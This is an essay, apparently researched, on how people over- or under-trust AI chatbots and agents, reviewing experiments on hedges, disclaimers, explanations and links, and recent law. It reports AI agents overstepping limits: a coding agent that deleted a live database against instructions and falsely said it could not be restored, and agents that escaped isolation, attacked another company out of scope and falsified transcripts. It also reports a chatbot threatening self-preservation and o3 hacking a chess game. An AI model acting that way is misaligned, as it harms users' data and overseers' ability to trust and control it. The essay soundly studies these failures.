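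In an experiment where participants tried to discover a rule about even numbers, 29.5 per cent of those who saw random examples succeeded. That was nearly five times the rate among those who got their examples from an ordinary GPT model that had not been told to flatter them. In such a case, the user reasons soundly but mistakenly gives the chatbot the benefit of the doubt, assuming that it picks examples to inform her.

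### Taking a system's words for a commitment

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, an American software investor, was building an application with Replit's AI coding agent. He had told it not to change anything more without his permission. According to his posts at the time, the agent then deleted the live database, which held records on more than a thousand executives and companies, and told him that he couldn't restore the data. He believed this at first, but when he tried Replit's rollback function, it worked.

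When an AI agent writes that it will leave a database alone, that sentence becomes part of the text from which it produces its next steps. This makes deletion less likely, but the agent can still delete the database unless someone has removed its permission to do so. Instructing an agent can feel like making an agreement with a contractor, but a contractor who agrees to leave a wall standing remembers the promise and would lose money or reputation by breaking it.

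Even a very reliable agent can fail in this way because it takes so many steps. If it respects an instruction 99.9 per cent of the time, and its lapses are independent, the chance of at least one lapse in 1,000 steps is

$$1 - 0.999^{1000} \approx 0.63$$

A user who has watched an AI system obey a hundred times has good reason to expect it to obey at the next step, but much less reason to expect it to do so for the whole project.

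Lemkin also made the mistake of believing the agent's account of the damage. When a database administrator says the backups are gone, he has normally checked. An agent can say so without checking because it sounds plausible after a deletion, just as the tenant's chatbot gave him thirty days without knowing where he lived. If Lemkin had kept believing the agent, he might have rebuilt by hand what he could have restored. An agent's report is more reliable if it includes the output of an actual check, which the user can often run himself.

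A more serious case followed in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing the computer security skills of AI agents. Hundreds of them went beyond their assigned tasks and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), agents joined the attack despite recognising in their written reasoning that it was out of scope.

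The investigators also found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7 per cent of the transcripts they evaluated. Developers commonly use such transcripts to find out what an agent did, but would be safer comparing them with records the agent can't edit.

### Reading malice or remorse into a fault

After the deletion, Replit's agent wrote that it had panicked. In a person, panic would explain a lapse and perhaps partly excuse it, and an apology would suggest that the person will take more care. But an agent asked why it did something will produce a plausible explanation, true or not, and its apology has no effect on the next session unless the software saves it. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced that the company would separate development databases from live ones, which would protect customers whether or not the agent feels sorry.

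People can also see malice where there is none. Shanahan and colleagues discuss Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which reportedly told a user in 2023 that it would probably choose its own survival over his. They point out that the training text is full of characters who fear death and fictional machines that attack people to protect themselves. Someone who thinks the threat revealed a hidden personality may try to get the chatbot to drop its politeness and show its "real" self, but according to the paper, he will only find another character. A developer who accepts this explanation will look instead for the prompts and training that make the threatening character likely.

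The right repair for an apparent lie often depends on whether the AI actually lied. Shanahan and colleagues distinguish three reasons for a false answer and suggest telling them apart by generating the answer again or asking in a different context. The last column lists the repair that seems to follow from each reason.

| Reason for the false answer | What repeated questions should show | Repair |
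|---|---|---|
| The model is making something up | The answers vary widely | Have it consult a source or admit that it doesn't know |
| The model has learned something false or outdated | The answer stays the same | Correct or update the information |
| The model is playing a deceptive character | The answer changes with what the listener knows | Find the instructions or training behind the character |

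Their example of a deceptive character is a chatbot that a crook has set up to sell used cars. One buyer knows a car's mileage but not its age, and another knows its age but not its mileage. The chatbot has to lie to each about something different, so one person who plays both buyers can catch it.

The tenant could do much the same. If he regenerates the reply several times and gets 14, 21 and 30 days, the chatbot is probably guessing. If he always gets 30 days, it may have learned the rule for another place. If it tells tenants 14 days and landlords 30, someone may have instructed it to mislead one group. This method can fail, because a chatbot that told everyone the same lie would appear to have made an honest mistake.

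Summerfield and colleagues describe researchers making similar errors. One study reported that models hacked a chess program to avoid losing. Summerfield and colleagues accept this for OpenAI's o3, which tried to rewrite the board position in 74 per cent of games. But the study also counted some unexpected moves as hacks because the model might have been trying to confuse its opponent, when it might simply have played badly. In another study, a model didn't tell an auditor about a questionable request from its company, and the researchers called this spontaneous deception. The model may not have classed the request as unethical. A developer who mistook such an omission for deceit would try to make the model more honest instead of teaching it what auditors want to know.

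METR found that the agents that first looked for ways to cheat usually had impossible tasks, which the test's designers had included by accident. If OpenAI had blamed the attack on the agents' bad character and looked no further, it might have left those tasks in place. Removing them wouldn't be enough, though, because deployed agents will also meet tasks they can't do. The Decoder reports that METR has since called for investigators of such incidents to check whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour, and whether the developer's planned countermeasures would address the cause.

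Attributing intentions to an AI agent can also misdirect blame. Nobody can fine an agent or make it pay for lost data. A customer who is angry with the agent may forget to ask why the company let it delete a live database.

### When the user is vulnerable

These errors could do the most harm to someone who depends on a chatbot to judge whether his beliefs are reasonable. *Technological folie à deux* (Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2025) describes how this might happen. A user confides a suspicion, say, that his colleagues are plotting against him. The chatbot has learned to agree, so it treats the suspicion as plausible. He takes this as the view of a knowledgeable friend and writes back with more conviction, which makes the chatbot more likely to agree again. If he also withdraws from other people, he loses those who might have contradicted him. Dohnány and colleagues expect the risk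 to be greater for isolated people and for people with psychosis, who tend to form confident beliefs on little evidence.

The evidence that chatbots have caused mental illness is weak, although some reported cases are very serious. The press has linked intense relationships with chatbots to delusions, suicide and attempted violence, and two of the researchers have seen similar patterns in patients with emerging psychosis or mania at British mental health clinics. They also cite news coverage of a lawsuit in which a mother says a chatbot led to her son's suicide. A lawsuit contains one side's allegations, and a case report can't show what would have happened without the chatbot, because someone who is becoming ill may talk to it for hours as a result of the illness.

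Case reports of psychosis among chatbot users would look much the same whether chatbots had no effect or raised the risk slightly. ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users in 2025. If 20 people in every 100,000 develop psychosis in a year, about 140,000 of those users would do so even if chatbots had no effect, and many would have talked to one about their delusions. If chatbots raised the risk by only 5 per cent, they would cause 7,000 additional cases a year.

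Other evidence is inconclusive. Dohnány and colleagues cite two studies, from OpenAI and MIT, in which heavy chatbot use was associated with more loneliness, isolation and emotional dependence, mainly among the most isolated participants. Lonely people may use chatbots more, so the association doesn't show that heavy use made participants lonelier. Some users also report benefits, including fewer suicidal thoughts.

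Dohnány and colleagues tested their theory with 300 simulated conversations in which GPT-4o-mini played both the user and the chatbot. Paranoia in either one increased paranoia in the other. But the researchers had assigned the chatbot one of six personas, some of which encouraged paranoia. The result is evidence about how this model adapts to a paranoid partner, but only weak evidence about people.

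Experiments support two steps of the theory. Ibrahim and colleagues found that warmth training reduced accuracy most when users expressed sadness, and Cheng and colleagues found that a single exchange with an agreeable chatbot can make people surer that they were right in a quarrel. But their participants were ordinary adults, and being too sure about a quarrel is far from a delusion. Whether seeing a mind in the chatbot makes people more susceptible is also uncertain. Dohnány and colleagues acknowledge that there is little direct evidence for this, and cite the quiz in which people followed ChatGPT more when they thought it intelligent but not when they thought it conscious.

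A doctor or relative doesn't have to wait for better studies before helping someone who has begun to rely on a chatbot to confirm frightening beliefs. That person needs help whether the chatbot caused the beliefs, strengthened them or went along with them.

### Dismissing goals as mere text

People who have learned not to trust a chatbot's warmth would also be mistaken to conclude that nothing it writes reflects a goal. This mistake is dangerous once the system can act. Shanahan and colleagues point out that a role-playing chatbot with access to email or a bank account can do real harm. A person tricked into sending his savings to a fraudulent account loses the money even if the software was only playing a thief.

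The events of July 2026 show what people with this attitude can miss. In METR's account, about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from each other found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. METR concluded that the attackers seemed to be trying mainly to find out how their test's automatic scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers.

A developer can protect the answers if those are what the agents want, but agents that want to understand the scorer might target any system that could contain a clue about it, even at another company. A developer who refused on principle to consider what the agents wanted would have no way to tell which systems to protect.

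This case also avoids some of the faults that Summerfield and colleagues found in earlier research. Nobody had written a story in which the agents were supposed to misbehave, and METR could count the agents and messages instead of relying on a few striking quotations. But the investigators drew partly on the agents' written reasoning, which may not reflect how a model reaches its decisions. They also had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI tools, which they describe as often unreliable. And the agents were taking a test, which limits what we can infer from their behaviour about ordinary work.

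Still, their actions are easier to explain with goals than without them. Some agents ran experiments that could have made them fail their own tasks, to gain information for the others. Someone who thought each agent wanted only to pass its own test would not have predicted this. Researchers can also test whether the agents have the goal METR proposes. If agents look for ways to fool the scorer because they can't pass honestly, most of them should stop when they get tasks they can do.

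Attributing beliefs to the agents also explains why they put a great deal of work into getting around a check that, as far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never built. They thought the scorer would read their transcripts and reject any answer they had obtained in the wrong way.

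## What brings trust closer to what a system deserves?

Believing an AI's warm words can be a serious mistake, but so can dismissing everything it writes. A remedy that only makes people more suspicious may replace the first mistake with the second. For factual answers, a remedy works if people follow fewer of the AI's wrong answers without following fewer of its right ones.

Suppose an AI answers 100 questions and gets 80 right. A user who rejects an answer uses her own instead, which is right half the time. The table compares a warning that makes her wary of every answer with a remedy that helps her spot the wrong ones.

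| | Right answers followed | Wrong answers followed | Her final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 72 of 80 | 18 of 20 | 77 |
| General warning | 48 of 80 | 12 of 20 | 68 |
| Selective remedy | 72 of 80 | 8 of 20 | 82 |

The warning cuts the number of wrong answers she follows by a third, but it cuts the number of right answers she follows by a third too, and her score drops by nine. A researcher who counted only the wrong answers she followed would call the warning a success. If the AI had been right only 20 times in 100, the same warning would have raised her score from 23 to 32. The warning lowers her trust by the same amount however much trust the system deserves, so it doesn't calibrate her trust.

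### Saying "I'm not sure"

How confidently an AI words its answer strongly affects whether people rely on it. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found that people relied on 4 per cent of answers that began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 68 per cent that began "I'm fairly sure it's" and 96 per cent that began "I am certain it's". Such phrases should help most when they match the model's real confidence, as in the simulation by Steyvers and colleagues.

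A hedge can help even when it carries no information. In September 2023, researchers gave 404 people in the United States eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. Most of them also saw replies from a fictional AI search engine, which was right on half the questions. For two groups, half the replies, chosen at random, began with a hedge. One group saw first-person hedges ("I'm not sure, but it seems...") and the other saw impersonal ones ("There is uncertainty, but it seems..."). Everyone could search the web. The table shows how often people's final answers matched the AI's.

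| Replies | Matched when the AI was right | Matched when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Never hedged | 89% | 67% |
| First-person group, unhedged replies | 92% | 56% |
| First-person group, hedged replies | 89% | 48% |
| Impersonal group, unhedged replies | 95% | 67% |
| Impersonal group, hedged replies | 83% | 52% |
| No AI replies shown | 78% | 35% |

The first-person hedge lowered agreement with wrong answers by eight percentage points and with right answers by three. The impersonal hedge lowered agreement by 15 and 12 points respectively, a larger but less selective effect. The hedges were placed at random and so didn't indicate which answers were wrong, which means the benefit probably came from people checking the answers. People in the first-person group reported searching the web for 34 per cent of hedged replies and 23 per cent of unhedged ones. This breakdown was exploratory,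 so the exact differences are uncertain.

People who saw first-person hedges got 73 per cent of all the questions right, compared with 64 per cent for people who saw no hedges and 74 per cent for people without the AI. The hedges therefore undid most of the harm from an AI that was wrong half the time, but people who saw them still did no better than those without the AI.

Later work is less encouraging about showing uncertainty in more detail. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, gave 192 people medical questions from the same collection, with answers from GPT-4o-mini. One group saw an uncertainty score for the whole reply, another saw scores for each step of the argument, and a third saw uncertain words shaded red. No display reliably improved accuracy. The shading made people agree with the AI more. The other two displays didn't, but they made people less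 sure of their own answers. People who saw scores for each step also did fewer web searches and opened fewer links, perhaps because they felt the answer had already been checked.

### A warning under every answer

Many chatbots always display a notice that they can make mistakes. The notice appears under right and wrong answers alike, so it gives no evidence about whether any particular answer is right. It can still help if it makes people think harder.

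In *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024), Bo, Wan and Anderson tested such a notice on 400 people. Participants answered two logic questions from law school admission tests and estimated the number of beans in two jars. They then saw GPT-4o's advice, which the researchers had arranged to be good or bad, and answered again. One group's advice ended with a reminder to "verify this information". Another group saw uncertain words highlighted. A third group saw advice that argued for an answer without stating it, so they had to work it out. The table covers only logic questions where the advice contradicted a participant's first answer.

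| Advice | Good advice followed | Bad advice followed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 66% | 56% |
| With disclaimer | 71% | 44% |
| With uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% |
| With the answer left implicit | 58% | 37% |

Much like the general warning in the first table, highlighting lowered the use of good and bad advice by similar amounts. The disclaimer appeared to help, as it was the only remedy that reliably improved the ratio between the rates of using good and bad advice, which Bo and colleagues use to measure appropriate reliance.

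That result needs replicating. The disclaimer didn't reliably improve the ratio for the jars, where the researchers tried three definitions of following advice. Counting the logic questions as well, they made four comparisons for each of three remedies, or twelve in total. If no remedy worked and the comparisons were independent, there would still be a 46 per cent chance that at least one would look reliable. Final accuracy on the logic questions didn't differ reliably between the groups either.

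Each participant also saw the disclaimer only a few times. Bo and colleagues expect people to get used to a fixed message, as hospital staff get used to frequent false alarms. *The Transparency Trap* (2026) also warns that people may take "this may be inaccurate" as a sign of honesty. The notice would then strengthen their belief in the chatbot's good motives without helping them judge its answers.

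### Making people think first

A cognitive forcing function is a step that interrupts the habit of accepting an answer. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to medicine and aviation. A doctor, for example, might have to name an alternative diagnosis before accepting the first one. An AI system can make people wait for its suggestion, ask for it, or commit to their own answer before seeing it.

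In the best-known test of this idea with AI, published in 2021, people looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement. The analysis covered 199 people. The simulated AI that offered help was right 75 per cent of the time. When it picked the wrong ingredient, people who immediately saw its suggestion and explanation picked the right one only 8 per cent of the time. The figure was 27 per cent with a forcing step and 49 per cent for people without the AI. Forcing steps reduced how often people followed wrong suggestions from 64 to 48 per cent.

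Across all the meals, however, people did about equally well with a forcing step and without one (57 and 56 per cent). These averages imply that the forcing steps lowered their scores by about five points when the AI was right, which cancelled most of the 19-point gain when it was wrong. If the AI had been right 90 per cent of the time and people had reacted the same way, the forcing steps would have lowered their overall score by two or three points.

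Tests with language models give little reason to expect more from forcing steps. In the experiment by Bo and colleagues, everyone had to answer before seeing the advice, which is itself a forcing step, yet people who got ordinary advice still followed 56 per cent of the bad advice. Leaving the answer implicit in the advice reduced this but took much more time. In the jar task, it also led many people to ignore the advice even when it was good. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 people judging the risk of violence by psychiatric patients, in which three kinds of forcing step failed to reduce bias from the AI's recommendations. They failed particularly among people who don't enjoy effortful thinking.

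Nearly all this research concerns single decisions. A user can write down her own answer before asking an AI about a deposit, but she can hardly do that before every reply in an hour-long conversation about her marriage. According to *AI Watchdog*, nobody seems to have tested whether forcing steps like this protect users from manipulation in longer conversations.

Telling people how they did may work better. Feedback and rewards together made Shaw and Nave's participants more discerning. But few users get such immediate feedback, since they often ask a chatbot because they don't know the answer.

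### Explanations and links

Explanations seem likely to help because they give people something to check. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 308 people who answered difficult questions with two possible answers, such as whether lungs or skin contain more water. Each of the AI's replies came with an explanation, three links to sources, both or neither. The AI was right half the time. The last column estimates people's accuracy if the AI had been right 90 per cent of the time and they had behaved the same way.

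| Reply | Right answers followed | Wrong answers followed | Accuracy in the experiment | Accuracy with a 90% accurate AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67% | 78% | 45% | 63% |
| With explanation | 78% | 83% | 48% | 72% |
| With links | 73% | 68% | 53% | 69% |
| With both | 80% | 77% | 52% | 74% |

People followed more wrong answers than right ones when they saw no explanation or links, because the researchers had chosen questions where the wrong answer sounded plausible. Explanations led people to follow more wrong answers, as critics fear, but the increase was larger for right answers. Links led people to follow more right answers and fewer wrong ones, which brought their trust closer to what the system deserved.

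The best choice depends on how accurate the AI is. Links alone gave the highest accuracy in the experiment, but links and explanations together would do better with any AI that is right more than about 57 per cent of the time. A developer with a fairly accurate model could reasonably keep the explanations, even though they make its mistakes more convincing.

Links worked even though 189 of the 308 participants never opened one. Those who opened a link after the system gave a wrong answer still gave that answer themselves 63 per cent of the time, although the sources were mostly accurate. The presence of links alone may also raise trust. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025), people rated answers with one citation as more trustworthy than answers with none, but five citations did no better than one. People trusted answers with random citations less than answers with valid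 ones, which suggests that at least some of them looked at the citations.

Readers can sometimes catch a mistake from the explanation alone. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, three of the wrong answers came with explanations that contradicted them. One claimed that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave population figures that work out to about half. People followed these answers 70 per cent of the time, compared with 83 per cent for wrong answers with consistent explanations. A missing step is harder to notice, and Park and colleagues suggest that readers may assume it was too obvious to mention.

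An explanation that argues only for the AI's answer does little to help readers find the answer's weak points. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) compared such explanations with ones that argued both for and against the answer. Participants judged answers to science and mathematics problems that were too hard for them to solve, and half the answers were wrong. The figures below are calculated from the accuracy rates the paper reports.

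| What participants saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 61% | 53% |
| Explanation in favour | 75% | 58% |
| The model's full reasoning | 76% | 55% |
| Summary of its reasoning | 65% | 52% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% |

In a study by Palod and colleagues, reasoning and one-sided explanations both raised people's acceptance of correct answers much more than their acceptance of wrong ones, although the researchers call both persuasive but not informative. Giving arguments both for and against an answer seemed to work better still. Acceptance of wrong answers fell by six points, but each group had only 25 people, so the fall could be due to chance.

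Research on earlier kinds of AI may explain why results vary. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the task. The tenant could check a link to the relevant law in a minute, but a page of fluent reasoning about deposits would not make the answer easier to check.

### Taking out the human touch

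*Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) attributes part of overreliance to models' style, including their follow-up questions and confident, expert tone. Developers could train models to write more plainly.

A plainer style would probably lower trust in right and wrong answers alike. When Kadambi and colleagues made a chatbot less warm, people trusted it less and found it less useful. They didn't measure whether people became better at rejecting wrong answers, and there is little reason to expect it, because a chatbot can sound equally cool whether it is right or wrong. Style may also matter less than content, since Cheng and colleagues found that flattery worked in a neutral tone too.

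Removing every humanlike phrase could do harm. In the experiment with medical questions, the humanlike hedge "I'm not sure" was more selective than the impersonal one and didn't make the AI seem more human than the impersonal one did. A developer might do better to keep phrases that describe the answer and remove those that claim a motive or feeling, such as "I care about you" or "I panicked". That would at least stop a chatbot from giving people false evidence of goodwill, although none of these experiments tested this approach.

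### What users will put up with

The commercial objection to these remedies is that people prefer a warm, confident chatbot and will switch to a competitor if theirs starts to hedge and nag. Some evidence supports this. In the experiment by Bo and colleagues, people rated the advice less helpful with any of the three remedies. First-person hedges lowered people's intention to use the medical search engine from 3.25 to 2.91 on a five-point scale. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* notes that people tend to find the most effective forcing steps the most frustrating.

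Adding links to a correct answer that had no explanation raised people's rating of how well the answer was justified from 2.6 to 4.5 on a seven-point scale, so a developer can help users catch mistakes without annoying them. Myra Cheng, Sunny Yu and Dan Jurafsky (2025) found in *HumT DumT* that people also preferred less humanlike chatbot replies in many contexts.

These ratings also come from short sessions in which most people never learned which answers were wrong. Someone who loses money because of a chatbot's confident mistake may later value one that warns her when it might be wrong, but a company can't count on that, because many users never discover such mistakes. If only one company adds an unpopular safeguard, it may lose customers, which is an argument for a law that binds its competitors too.

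### What the law requires

Most of the current rules tell people that they are talking to a machine, and fewer concern what the machine is for.

| Rule | Date | What it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, duty to disclose an AI | 2 August 2026 | That it is a machine |
| EU AI Act, awareness of automation bias | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 | Trust in competence |
| California's companion chatbot law | 1 January 2026 | That it is a machine, and some safety risks |
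| China's rules on humanlike AI services | 15 July 2026 | That it is a machine, and what it is designed to do |

Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design AI systems so that people know when they are interacting with one, unless this is obvious. The tenant already knew they were dealing with an AI. Disclosure protects people from impersonation but does little for those who know that a chatbot is software and still think it means well. In Cheng and colleagues' study, labelling replies as an AI's didn't protect participants from flattery.

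Article 14 of the EU AI Act deals with trust in a system's competence. It requires providers of high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, to enable the people overseeing them to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a system's output automatically or too much. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amending law has postponed the duties for high-risk systems until December 2027 for uses the Act lists, such as hiring, and until August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. These duties don't cover an ordinary chatbot that answers questions about deposits. Awareness may also work like a general warning, so to improve people's decisions, a provider would have to test whether they reject the recommendations they should.

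The EU Act comes closest to addressing motives in Article 5, which has applied since February 2025. It bans systems that use purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour in ways that cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. Much everyday flattery would not meet that threshold.

The California law SB 243 covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship. If a reasonable person could mistake the chatbot for a human, the operator must say clearly that it is not one. At least every three hours, the operator must also remind users it knows to be minors that they are talking to an AI and should take a break. Operators must have a protocol for dealing with suicidal thoughts. These duties can protect people who trust a companion chatbot too much, but they don't require the chatbot to put the user's interests first.

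China's rules appear to go furthest in addressing providers' motives. The draft that China's internet regulator published in December 2025 barred providers from using emotional traps to induce unreasonable decisions, and from making dependence or the replacement of social contact a design goal. It also required services to tell users they were talking to an AI and to suggest a pause after two hours of continuous use. The South China Morning Post reported in July 2026 that ByteDance and Alibaba would disable custom humanlike agents as the rules' start date approached.

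A ban on certain design goals concerns what Lee and See call a system's purpose, so an inspector could enforce it by asking, for example, whether a company trains its chatbot to keep lonely users talking.
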